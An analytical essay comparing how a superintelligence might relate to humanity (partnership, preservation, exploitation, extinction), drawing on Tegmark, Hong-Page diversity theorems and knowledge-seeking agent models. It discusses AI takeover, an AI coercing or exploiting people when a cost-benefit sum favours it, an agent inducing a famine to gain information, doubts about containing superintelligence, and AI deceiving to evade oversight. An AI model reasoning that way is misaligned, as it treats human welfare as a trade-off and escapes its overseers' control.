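# Partnership, preservation and exploitation as possible relations between a superintelligence and humanity

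## What the three relations are and how they differ

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, though Microsoft and other companies say they are trying to. If such a system were free to decide how to treat people, it might work with them (partnership), keep them alive without working with them (preservation), or use them for what they produce (resource use, which in its worse forms is exploitation). These three relations describe what people's position would be if they survived the arrival of a superintelligence, while much of the writing on the subject asks whether they would survive.

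IEEE's *Hyper Intelligence* gives a widely cited definition of superintelligence as a system that far outperforms people in "virtually all" domains. That definition excludes machines with only a limited set of strengths, such as a chess program.

Suppose a superintelligence wants to settle the open problems of number theory while several thousand research mathematicians are alive. It could ask them for ideas. They may decline, and their answers sometimes change which problem it works on or which line of proof it follows. This is partnership, in which people contribute to shared work or decisions, can refuse, and can change the outcome. The AI could instead make sure the mathematicians have food, safety and libraries, but never read their work. This is preservation, in which the AI keeps people alive but neither relies on their contributions nor shares decisions with them. Or it could keep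 them producing proofs, choosing the problems itself and taking the results. This is resource use, in which the AI treats people as a source of something it wants and sets the terms itself. Resource use becomes exploitation when people cannot refuse or when it harms them.

Proofs stand in here for human outputs generally: text, ideas, judgements, art, even behaviour that an AI might want to observe.

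### Four questions

Four questions separate the relations from one another and from the outcome in which people disappear.

| | Does the AI use what people produce? | Do people share in decisions? | Can they refuse? | Does it care about them for their own sake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Preservation | No | No | Perhaps; the AI asks for no work, but they may be unable to leave | Usually, though other motives are possible |
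| Resource use | Yes | No | Sometimes; if not, it is exploitation | Perhaps a little |
| Extinction or neglect | No | No | No | No, or too little to protect them |

Some cases fall near the boundaries between these relations. A mathematician who sells proofs to an AI at a fair price, and is free to stop whenever she likes, is not exploited. Whether she is free to stop depends on what happens to her after she refuses. But if her views on what is worth proving never change what the AI does, she is a supplier and the relation is still resource use. If an AI consults people out of politeness and then does what it had already planned, the relation is preservation.

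The question about care can be answered independently of the other three, because it concerns the AI's motive and they concern the terms on which people live. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves a further goal. Care for its own sake means valuing people's lives or welfare even when they serve no further goal. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, makes a similar distinction, listing intrinsic moral worth and instrumental utility among the angles from which a superintelligence might judge humanity, along with others such as aesthetic appreciation and historical significance. An AI with no care at all could be a scrupulous partner if free mathematicians gave it better ideas. An AI that cared a great deal might keep people out of every important decision, as parents do with small children.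 An AI could also preserve people without feeling any affection for them. Van Belle proposes an "insurance" principle, on which advanced minds would guard older species because qualities lost with them might be impossible to recover. Van Belle attaches high confidence to this principle, but also states that the whole list of principles lacks empirical support and that the confidence levels are subjective, so the principle establishes only a possible motive.

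Being useful is no protection in itself. People value sharks for their fins and rhinoceroses for their horn, as Van Belle remarks, and both animals have suffered for it.

The case for partnership also uses the terms cognitive diversity and augmentation. Cognitive diversity is the set of differences in how minds represent problems, search for solutions and make errors. If the mathematicians' habits of thought lead them to something the AI would miss, the AI has an instrumental reason to ask them. Augmentation means raising human mental ability through AI tools, brain implants, genetic change or moving a mind to a computer. Without it, the mathematicians may be unable to follow the AI's work well enough to add anything. This creates a possible dilemma, because augmentation might also remove the differences that made their contributions worth having.

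### The outcome in which people disappear

An AI might do none of these things. It might kill people deliberately, or pursue its projects without regard to them and destroy what they need to survive. The physicist Max Tegmark illustrated the second case in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* with the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who bears ants no malice but floods their anthill anyway.

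Neglect can look like preservation for a while. In the mathematical example, leaving the mathematicians alone counts as preservation only if the AI would also not cover their farmland with solar panels when it wanted more electricity. An argument for any of the three relations therefore has to show why a superintelligence would choose it over extinction or neglect, as well as over the other two. If willing mathematicians produce better proofs than coerced ones, that favours partnership over exploitation, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would want proofs from either.

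### Whether the AI can choose

The AI's preferences among these outcomes matter only if it can act on them. Microsoft AI proposes to build a superintelligence that could not act on its preferences. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, by its chief executive (Suleyman, 2025), describes a "subordinate, controllable AI" that works only in the service of people. It would have restricted autonomy and tend to be specialised by domain, such as medical diagnosis.

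In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for such models. According to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*, the code would require models to accept interruption, correction and shutdown, and would forbid them to set their own goals or widen a task beyond what people had authorised. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) explains that customers could adjust a model's behaviour but not override these requirements.

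Under this arrangement people set the terms, so they would not need to be useful to the AI or win its affection. It is unclear whether anyone can build such an arrangement. Suleyman writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer for how to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter. NDTV Profit reports that Microsoft has not yet trained its models on the code and acknowledges that written objectives cannot ensure that a model follows the intended aims. In a later essay, covered in CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings*, Suleyman argued that controlling a system that believes it has rights "may well be impossible". He opposes such rights partly because he thinks present systems are not conscious. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reports that Suleyman would consider granting them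 if he saw evidence of consciousness.

Researchers disagree about whether humans could keep control of a superintelligence. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. In their example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects gradual development and countermeasures to keep the risks manageable. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. Some informed people therefore reject the assumption that a superintelligence would be free to choose its relation to humanity, and any claim about which relation it would choose depends on that assumption.

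### Earlier classifications

Tegmark's book contains the best-known list of futures with advanced AI, and Conn (2017) briefly summarises its twelve scenarios in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. Four of them contain no superintelligence. Either a surveillance state bans the research, society returns to pre-modern technology, humanity destroys itself by other means, or humans, cyborgs and minds moved to computers live together in an "egalitarian utopia". In the "gatekeeper" scenario, people build a superintelligence whose only purpose is to prevent another, and which otherwise interferes as little as it can. Van Belle leaves out the gatekeeper, the surveillance state, the return to older technology and the self-destruction. Van Belle reworks the other eight scenarios as seven, merging the egalitarian utopia with a libertarian one, and adds humanity's role and a rating of the outcome from the human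 point of view. The last column below applies the four questions to Van Belle's versions.

| Scenario | Humanity's role | Rating | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian or egalitarian utopia | Peaceful coexistence | Very good | Preservation or partnership, depending on whether the AI relies on people for anything |
| Protector god | Life in a heavenlike world with help that may be invisible | Very good | Preservation |
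| Benevolent dictator | Subjects governed for their own benefit | Good | Preservation |
| Descendants | Parents in the care of their children | Good | Preservation |
| Enslaved god | Masters of an AI that serves human elites | Good or bad | None of the three, since the AI cannot choose |
| Zookeeper | Some people kept alive and, to an extent, cared for | Very bad | Preservation |
| Conquerors | Everyone dies | Horrible | Extinction |

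Preservation appears in at least four rows, rated from very good to very bad. Those rows differ in how kindly the AI behaves and how people feel about it. Conn's summary defines the zookeeper scenario by people's feelings, saying that they "lament their fate". It defines the conquerors scenario by the AI's motive, which is that it sees humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. The protector god scenario combines motive and feeling, with an AI that maximises human happiness while preserving people's sense of controlling their own destiny. This is not a partnership, because feeling in control does not give people a share in decisions.

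This mixture leads readers of the same book to classify its scenarios differently. Innovation Vista's chapter summary judges the zookeeper by motive, grouping it with the protector god as friendly AI that wants to coexist, while Van Belle judges it by outcome and calls it "very bad". Van Belle also suggests that a superintelligence might set up a "zoo" or Garden of Eden in which people live happily. Summaries of "Descendants" disagree about whether humanity survives. In Conn's, AIs replace humanity and give it a graceful exit, so people go extinct but approve of it, while in Van Belle's the parents live on in their children's care. The merged utopias also differ, because superintelligences live alongside people in the libertarian one, while in the egalitarian one, as Innovation Vista explains, nobody has enough incentive to build any.

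Tegmark's different purpose explains much of this. IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0* mentions that he invited people to vote online for the scenario they would prefer, and anyone choosing a future wants to know how it would feel to live there. The list has a larger gap for working out what an AI would choose, because no superintelligence in Conn's twelve summaries needs anything that people produce. The list omits the use of people as a resource, and partnership is at most compatible with the libertarian utopia, where property rights maintain peace between people and machines.

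In The Technium's *Pets, Aliens, Spirits, and Slaves*, technology writer Kevin Kelly describes five ways for people to relate to AIs. Some AIs will seem like pets or working animals, bred for particular jobs. Others will be like aliens, good collaborators because they think differently. Spirits are mild, persistent intelligences that inhabit a building or a power grid, and slaves do the unpleasant work. Kelly considers the fifth mode, the overlord, highly unlikely because he doubts that any mind can excel in every direction at once.

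Three of Kelly's modes come close to the relations defined here if the parties are reversed. An AI could keep people as pets, collaborate with them as interesting aliens, or work them as slaves. But Kelly distinguishes his modes by different criteria, defining the pet by its design and limited autonomy, the slave by how it is treated, and the overlord by its superior power. His overlord also both takes over and kills everyone, though an AI could well do one without the other.

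### A simple comparison of payoffs

The following device comes from none of these works. It is a piece of bookkeeping, made for this comparison, that keeps motives and outcomes in separate columns. For any relation, let

V = C + W − R − M

where V is the relation's value to the AI, C is what people add to its goals, W is any weight it gives to their welfare, R is the resources they use (counted at what the AI could otherwise have done with them), and M is the cost of managing them. Instrumental reasons enter through C, and care for its own sake through W. A world without people scores zero, ignoring the cost of bringing it about.

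An example with invented figures shows how the ranking can change. The AI in it gives no weight to welfare. Partnership with the mathematicians brings in 10 and uses 2 in resources and 3 in management, for a net value of 5. Forced work brings in 8 and uses 1 in resources and 4 in guarding unwilling people, for a net value of 3. Preservation brings in nothing and uses 1 in resources and 1 in management, for a net value of −2. Partnership therefore ranks highest. If better surveillance cuts the figure for guarding from 4 to 1, the value of forced work rises to 6 and exploitation overtakes partnership.

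If the original figures are restored but the AI outgrows its helpers, so that their ideas are worth only 1 to it whether free or forced, partnership and forced work both fall to −4, and the world without people scores higher than every relation. If the AI also cares about people, assigning a value of 3 to people living well and 0 to people under compulsion, partnership comes to −1 and preservation to 1, so it keeps the mathematicians but stops consulting them.

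An AI indifferent to welfare has a reason to keep people only while C exceeds the sum of R and M. If C is zero, W alone has to outweigh R and M, but it can be small if they are small. Van Belle expects keeping people well to be a negligible burden for a sufficiently advanced system. When partnership and exploitation both have a net value above zero, the choice between them depends largely on whether people think better when they are free and on how hard it is to compel them.

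The sum leaves out absolute rules, a kind of motive that may matter a good deal. An AI might treat some acts as forbidden no matter what it would gain from them, for instance because it had promised never to coerce anyone and kept its promises. No value of W can represent such a rule, because a large enough C could always outweigh it.

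## The case for partnership based on the value of different minds

Even a superintelligence with no concern for human welfare might find people worth the resources they use, because they think differently from it and could notice things it had missed.

1. Every mind has blind spots, meaning solutions it overlooks and errors it tends to repeat.
2. Minds with different origins tend to have different blind spots.
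3. Combining minds with different blind spots gives better results than relying on one of them.
4. A superintelligence that wants better results therefore has an instrumental reason to work with people.

There is a good argument that even very powerful minds have blind spots. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) illustrates it with chess. With about 30 possible moves per turn and about 60 turns per game, there are some 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. No computer could examine them all, and outside chess the possibilities have no limit. A mind therefore has to judge in advance what is relevant and ignore the rest, and sometimes it will ignore something that mattered.

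An AI's blind spots are less certain to differ from people's. According to Heylighen, people's sense of what matters comes from natural selection, which gave them pain, fear and curiosity as guides. A language model's comes from predicting text and from people's ratings of its answers. But people wrote the text, and Heylighen argues that models absorb human values from it along with human knowledge. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of an online book about intelligence, describes these models as compressed distillations of humanity's collective intelligence. A superintelligence that developed from such a model could share many human blind spots, though one that learned mainly from its own experiments would be more likely to have different ones.

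### Averaging guesses

Much of the mathematics behind the claim that combining minds helps comes from Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan. His diversity prediction theorem applies when several people each guess a number. Let θ be the true value, sᵢ the guess of person i, and c the average of all the guesses. Then

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

The squared error of the group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members' guesses minus the variance of those guesses, which measures how widely they spread around their own average.

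Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 90, 96 and 120. Their average is 102, so the group's squared error is 4. The individual errors are −10, −4 and 20, with squares of 100, 16 and 400, which average 172. The guesses lie −12, −6 and 18 away from 102, with squares of 144, 36 and 324, which average 168. The theorem gives 172 − 168 = 4, which matches the group's squared error. Here the group is also more accurate than its best member, whose squared error is 16.

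The proof splits each person's error into two parts, the difference between the guess and the group's average and the error of that average. Squaring the sum of these parts and averaging over everyone eliminates the cross term, because differences from an average always add up to zero. The theorem is therefore true of any set of numbers. It guarantees that the squared error of the group's average is no larger than the average squared error of its members, but not that the group will beat its best member.

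It also does not follow that more diversity is better. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, argues that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the formula. If the guess of 120 becomes 140, the variance rises from 168 to about 497, but the average individual squared error rises more, from 172 to 572, so the group's squared error rises from 4 to about 75. If everyone guesses the correct value, 100, diversity and error are both zero. Differences help when errors are in opposite directions and cancel out. How often this happens depends on error correlation, the degree to which two minds tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions.

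### Taking turns at a problem

Estimating a number is a narrow task, and a superintelligence might care more about finding new solutions. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the benefits of diversity in problem solving to "superadditivity", in which tools achieve more in combination than separately. The main support for this claim is a computer simulation and a theorem in Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

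The simulation used 2,000 points in a ring, each with a random value. A solver was a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20, which allowed 6,840 possible solvers. Each solver tried its steps in turn, moved whenever one led to a higher value, and stopped when none of the three helped. A team of ten solvers chosen at random did better than a team of the ten with the highest individual scores. Hong and Page attributed this to the best solvers being similar and so getting stuck in the same places. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains that the diversity in question is cognitive, not a matter of race, gender or age.

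The theorem needs the following conditions:

- A solver takes any starting solution and returns one at least as good, and using the same solver twice achieves no more than using it once.
- Every solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
- Wherever the group stands short of the best solution, some solver in the pool can improve on it.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.
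- Solvers take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none can make progress.
- All solvers rank solutions in the same way, and no two solutions tie.
- The pool contains an unlimited number of copies of each solver.

Under these conditions, if the numbers are large enough, a random group outperforms a group of the same size containing the best solvers from a bigger random sample. *The Logic of Diversity*, an article on Page's work, calls the conditions "very general".

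Romaniega gives an example small enough to check by hand, with four possible solutions, a to d. Each column shows where a solver goes from a given start.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

If all starting points are equally likely, Solver 1 has the best average value, 0.75, while the others average about 0.69. But starting from a, any number of copies of Solver 1 will reach b and stop. If Solver 2 joins, it moves the group from b to c, and Solver 1 then moves the group to d.

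The mathematician Abigail Thompson thinks the theorem contains little more than this. *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (Thompson 2014) compares a pool of six solvers to the faces of a die. Fifty rolls, which represent the random group, will almost certainly include all six solvers. Ten thousand rolls will almost certainly include at least fifty copies of the best solver, and these make up the "best fifty". By assumption, the full set of solvers always succeeds and the best solver sometimes fails, so the random group does better. Page had written that the theorem was true "just as 1+1 = 2 is true" and had recommended keeping it in mind when choosing two hundred employees from thousands. Thompson replies that an employer cannot clone applicants. She also found that the theorem is false without a rule against ties, which Hong and Page had not stated.

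She objects to the simulation on different grounds. She reproduced the original result, but when she assembled groups with the greatest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the random groups succeeded because of their randomness, which often improves search methods, rather than their diversity.

Page responded to Thompson, and others published rejoinders that, according to Romaniega, concentrated on the simulation. Romaniega sides with Thompson. He removes the clones and other assumptions he considers unrealistic, and derives a theorem in which ability beats diversity. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, also replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.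 The results depend heavily on the random landscape. On smoother landscapes, where good solutions tend to lie near other good solutions, groups of the best performers do better, although a larger pool of search methods can give the advantage back to diverse groups.

The criticisms still allow a more modest claim. Romaniega argues that the theorem really requires a solver who can improve on the places where others fall short. A partner who could do that would be worth having, even if "diversity trumps ability" describes the theorem poorly.

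### A group with one vastly better member

Thompson points out that the best method in the simulation would be to check the value of every point. A solver that did this would never need help, and the theorem excludes it by assuming that every solver sometimes fails. But a superintelligence could be far better than people without being perfect, so excluding perfect solvers does not settle whether a superintelligence would need human help.

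Romaniega's example covers such a case if we add a fourth solver that goes straight to d from b or c but gets stuck at a. Its average is about 0.81, the highest of the four. Solver 3, one of the two weakest, can move it from a to b, and from there it reaches d. Solver 2 has the same average as Solver 3 but can't help, because it also gets stuck at a. A weak mind can therefore help a much stronger one if it can make progress at the point where the stronger one is stuck.

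Hong and Page's theorem assumes that some solver can improve any solution that isn't already the best one. It gives no reason to think that people could improve a superintelligence's solutions. It also assumes that each solver can start from where the last one finished, but a mathematician cannot continue a half-finished proof that she doesn't understand. And it assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as an improvement, although people and an AI might want different things. Finally, the model leaves out the time an AI would have to spend explaining its work and checking the replies.

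The averaging theorem is no more reassuring. Suppose the true value is 100, and an AI that guesses 100.5 joins the three people who guessed 90, 96 and 120. The AI's own squared error is 0.25, but averaging all four guesses with equal weights gives a squared error of about 2.6, roughly ten times as large.

The AI could give human guesses less weight. Suppose neither the AI's guesses nor a person's are systematically too high or too low, the average squared error is 1 for the AI and 100 for the person, and their errors are independent. The best weight for the person's guess is then 1/101, and including it cuts the expected squared error by about 1 per cent. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.1, the best weight is zero.

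A large number of people could make up for some of this. If their errors were independent, the average guess of a thousand people would have an expected squared error of 0.1, a tenth of the AI's. But human errors are correlated, and if the correlation between any two people's errors were 0.2, the crowd's expected squared error could never fall below 20, however many people took part. The value of a large human population to a superintelligence would therefore depend heavily on how independently people thought.

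The value of different minds also depends on the task. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity matters more than individual ability in estimating quantities, while ability tends to matter more in hard technical or mathematical problems. A superintelligence would therefore have less use for human partners in number theory than in estimating how a society would respond to a new policy. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* notes that empirical studies have found both positive and negative effects of diversity on the performance of human groups, and the gaps in ability within such groups are small compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence.

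### From useful differences to partnership

An AI that found human ideas useful could still take them without giving people any say. The averaging formula gives the same answer whether people offer their guesses freely or under orders. The argument needs a further premise to favour partnership over resource use, most plausibly that the AI does not know what it is missing. If it knew which line of proof it had overlooked, it could pursue that line itself or order a mathematician to do so. Without that knowledge, it may do better with mathematicians who are free to choose their own problems, refuse ones they think badly posed, and argue with its choices.

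This argument is more convincing when the AI's blind spot is about which questions to ask than when the AI only wants answers to questions it has already chosen. It is also not specific to humans. An AI might build other minds that differ from it more than people do, or trade with people for reasons unrelated to how they think.

### Forecasts of cooperation

Heylighen comes close to predicting partnership. He argues that living things respond to many partly independent values rather than pursuing one goal. These values, such as hunger, fear and concern for others, hold one another in check. If an animal approaching food hears a twig crack, for example, fear takes over from hunger. He calls this value pluralism "an essential mechanism" that keeps intelligence adaptive in an unpredictable world, and he thinks a superintelligence would keep it. In his view, an AI with a single overriding goal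 would be inflexible and would have to search through everything that might bear on that goal, which is impossible.

The pluralism Heylighen describes exists inside a single mind, so an AI that had learned many competing values could have it without human partners with different values. He argues for human involvement because new knowledge has to be gathered by acting in the world. He thinks that people, supported by AI and scientific instruments, do this best, and that no independent AI could do it however much computing power it had. He therefore expects a "Global Brain", a network in which people and AI exchange data and ideas and compensate for one another's limitations. The weak point is his claim that AI could not gather the knowledge alone. He accepts that a robotic body should give an AI a more realistic experience of the world, which would reduce its need for people to observe and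 act for it.

In his forecast, AI also could not choose its partners, because he holds that it has only the goals its users give it. People would cooperate with it much as they do with their other tools, only more closely.

The Antikythera chapter presents AI as the next "major evolutionary transition", an idea it borrows from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In such a transition, entities that once reproduced independently join into a larger whole that reproduces only as a unit, they divide labour among themselves, and new ways of storing and passing on information arise. The origin of complex cells is one example. The chapter adds farming, cities and the Industrial Revolution, and treats the last as a symbiosis between people and heat engines. It describes the transition to AI as a symbiosis of human and electronic minds. These precedents are somewhat reassuring about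 survival, since complex cells did not replace bacteria and social insects did not replace solitary ones.

They offer much less support for partnership. Parts of a larger whole often lose the ability to live outside it, and the chapter compares city dwellers to cells in a body. It warns that "dependency is vulnerability", giving the example of an electromagnetic pulse that would destroy most electronics and cause mass death in the United States. People who could not survive without an AI would find it hard to refuse it anything. Farming is an even less encouraging precedent, because it made people, animals and plants depend on one another but gave cattle no say in how a farm is run. Symbiosis in this broad sense therefore includes resource use as well as partnership.

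### Proposals to build for partnership

Other authors treat partnership as something people would have to design into an AI. Their case depends less on the value of different minds, because an AI built to consult people would do so even when people's advice added little. But their proposals are not evidence of what an AI would choose if nobody had shaped its motives.

Schwitzgebel (2026), a philosopher, argues in *Humble Superintelligence* that developers could probably make a superintelligence humble, cautious and multilateral. A humble AI would accept a real chance that someone who disagreed with it was right. Schwitzgebel compares it to a professor who knows far more about Kant than the undergraduates do, and could easily out-argue them, yet accepts that a student may be right about a point of interpretation. A cautious AI would try an intervention on a small scale and wait to see how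 others reacted. A multilateral AI would seek approval before acting, and would not manipulate people to get it.

Schwitzgebel worries about agents that do whatever they calculate to be best. An agent that can bring about an outcome alone may do so even when 99 per cent of people think the outcome worse. His proposal that agents ask others first is a safeguard against their own mistakes, so it shares the premise that even a very capable mind has blind spots. But the others need not be human, since Schwitzgebel would include superintelligences with different designs and goals. He adds that no superintelligence could foresee everything in a world that contained others like it, because predicting another system might require running all of that system's reasoning.

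Schwitzgebel also takes Daoism as a model, imagining a superintelligence that regards people as a nature lover regards wild animals and lets events take their course. This relation would be preservation rather than partnership. A reader, Jared Harris, objected that such an AI might end up protecting natural beauty against people's wishes, or manipulating people without their noticing, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

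In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's research laboratory FAIR, propose that developers train AI specifically to collaborate with human researchers on AI research. The two would work together on everything from choosing problems and building benchmarks to designing experiments and analysing errors. Weston and Foerster argue that this would be faster than leaving AI to improve itself, because AI cannot yet do that fully and because people and AI currently excel in different areas. They also consider it safer, since people could steer the work at each stage. They hope the result will be "co-superintelligence", in which AI raises human abilities, as well as its own, beyond their present level.

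The argument from different skills is temporary by the paper's own forecast, which is that AI will eventually surpass people by a large margin on every measure of task performance. The paper nevertheless envisions people as "a necessary, but maximally augmented" part of all decision-making. If the forecast is right, people would remain necessary only if augmentation kept them useful or the system's designers required their involvement. The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment comparing joint research with autonomous research.

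In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), Zeng, Zhao and colleagues doubt that people could simply impose their values on a superintelligence, which might resist and might have no clear motive to keep learning from them. They propose a "symbiotic society" in which people and AI shape values together and human values change too. Their plan combines external oversight, in which people make the final decisions, with an inner disposition in the AI to put human well-being first. They hope to produce that disposition by giving AI self-awareness, empathy and an understanding of other minds.

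Partnership on this plan would rest mainly on care, so it could continue after human ideas stopped being useful. That is an advantage over the argument from blind spots, provided that someone can work out how to make a machine care. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a good understanding of other minds could also use that understanding to deceive people and evade oversight. The two parts of the plan may also conflict, because a sufficiently persuasive AI could change the values that guide people's final decisions.

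## The case for preservation without collaboration

A superintelligence that no longer needed human advice might still keep people alive. It might learn something from watching them, be wary of the consequences of killing them, find them interesting, or care about them a little. None of these motives depends on people having good ideas, so any of them could remain even if the argument from different minds no longer applied.

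### People as a source of information

Understanding the world helps an AI achieve almost any goal, so it has an instrumental reason to learn. One argument for preservation treats learning as compression, or replacing data with a shorter set of patterns that can generate it. On this view, a simulation only works out the consequences of patterns the AI already has, as when a chess program plays against itself. New patterns have to come from outside, and rich outside sources are rare. Stars and gas giants are simple compared with a city. Human civilisation is the richest source anyone knows of, so an AI that destroyed it would lose data it might never recover. An AI that interfered with people would partly be studying its own influence, so it would do best to watch from a distance.

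An AI that kept people to learn from their behaviour would, strictly speaking, be using them as a resource, because people would produce the behaviour and the AI would set the terms. If it only watched, though, people would notice little difference from preservation. How far the two differed in practice would therefore depend largely on whether watching is the best way to learn from people.

Critics doubt that a free and contented society is the best way to arrange matter to produce novelty. People forced to spend their lives inventing might produce more, and so might engineered organisms or a machine designed to behave chaotically. Defenders reply that such sources would be contaminated, much as a language model learns less from text that other models wrote.

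A formal model helps test both sides. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an artificial agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. The agent begins with a set of hypotheses about how the world works. Each hypothesis ν has a weight w(ν), the agent's confidence in it, and assigns a probability ν(e) to every observation e that might follow an action. The agent's overall prediction is the weighted average ξ(e) = Σ w(ν)ν(e). After each observation, the agent multiplies every weight by ν(e)/ξ(e), so hypotheses that predicted the observation better than average gain weight.

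Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, improved the design. Their agent values an observation by how much it reduces the entropy of the weights, which measures how uncertain the agent is about which hypothesis is true. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, derives the gain that the agent should expect from an action:

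expected information gain = Σ over ν of w(ν) × [Σ over e of ν(e) log₂(ν(e)/ξ(e))]

The part in square brackets measures how far one hypothesis's predictions are from the average prediction. If all the hypotheses predict the same thing, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the agent expects to learn nothing, however random the outcome.

Suppose an AI has two equally likely hypotheses about a town that is voting on a dam. Under one, each resident votes yes with probability 0.9, and under the other, with probability 0.1. Watching one resident vote has an expected gain of 0.53 bits. Watching someone toss a coin the AI knows is fair has an expected gain of zero, although the vote and the toss are equally hard to predict. After the first vote, the AI is 90 per cent confident in one hypothesis, and the expected gain from the next vote falls to 0.21 bits. Once it is certain which hypothesis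 is right, it learns nothing from further votes, even though it still cannot be sure how any given resident will vote.

Orseau's first agent did not distinguish ignorance from noise, because it valued any observation it had considered improbable. That approach works only in a world without real randomness. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, he conceded that the agent might stare at television static for ever. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that noise distracts this agent from working out which possible world it is in. On a simulated grid with one square that produces random observations, older agents get stuck watching that square, while the improved agent ignores it and explores the rest.

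A knowledge-seeker therefore does not value complexity for its own sake. Human life could stay varied and surprising long after an AI had learned its regularities. The expected gains from all future observations cannot add up to more than the agent's present uncertainty, which is one bit in the dam example. An agent that considers every computable world never becomes completely certain, because it cannot rule out some hypotheses. *AIXIjs* gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Doubts like this apply to emeralds as much as to people, so they give the agent no special reason to keep people.

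The model also weakens the case for leaving people undisturbed. Every hypothesis takes the agent's own actions as inputs, so the agent can allow for its interference when interpreting its observations. Suppose two hypotheses agree about how people behave when food is plentiful, but one predicts that they will share food in a famine and the other that they will hoard it. The agent can't tell which is right by watching a well-fed town, but it would gain one bit of information by causing a famine. The formula has no term for the harm, so the agent would have no objection to doing this, though it might leave most towns alone as a control group.

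Orseau gives some support to the claim that simulations teach nothing. He told MIRI that an agent cannot supply itself with new knowledge because it already knows whatever it would put into the world. That is true of an ideal agent that has worked out everything its hypotheses imply, but no real machine could do this. Leike and Hutter show how to compute nearly optimal knowledge-seeking only in the limit, which means that their program's answers eventually become accurate but the program cannot detect when they have. A real AI would therefore have plenty to learn from calculation. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, started with only the rules of chess, learned by playing against itself, and beat one of the strongest existing programs.

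A knowledge-seeking AI that destroyed people would still lose whatever it had yet to learn from them, so if it planned far ahead, it would have a reason to finish studying them first. Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent avoids inescapable traps, but human extinction would not be such a trap, because the AI could go on exploring everything else.

An AI that wanted knowledge only as a means might lose interest sooner. *AIXIjs* includes a theorem about AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises its reward in whatever computable world it inhabits. In some worlds, AIXI eventually judges its policy good enough and stops exploring, although a better one exists. BayesExp, a design by Tor Lattimore, resumes exploring whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time. An AI of that design might keep returning to people as long as they were still among the better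 things to study.

### A curious AI

Elon Musk has made the best-known version of this argument. When he launched his AI company xAI in 2023, he proposed to build an AI that was as curious as possible and wanted to understand the universe. He expected it to favour humanity's survival, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. He had earlier compared humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, which humans could wipe out but are glad to have around.

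Musk's claim differs from the argument about information if "interesting" means more than "informative". A person can enjoy a familiar piece of music without learning anything from it, and an AI interested in people in that way might never lose interest. But its designers would have to give it that particular attitude, and training it to seek the truth would not obviously do so. A drive to reduce uncertainty is also a kind of curiosity, and the famine example shows that it offers people little protection.

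Chimpanzees are also a mixed precedent. People have found them fascinating for over a century, yet they have lost much of their habitat in that time. Scientific curiosity also put many of them in laboratories, and the US National Institutes of Health ended its support for invasive research on them only in 2015. Their protection has come from concern for their welfare and the laws based on it. Curiosity can encourage such concern, since people who study an animal often become attached to it, but nobody knows whether the same would happen in an AI.

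### Caution

An AI uncertain about the future might preserve people without expecting to gain anything from them, because it could not easily undo their extinction. If it expects to learn much more, it has an instrumental reason to preserve them, since it may later discover a use for them that it cannot yet imagine. It may also misunderstand the goals that training gave it, and if so, extinction would be among the hardest mistakes to correct.

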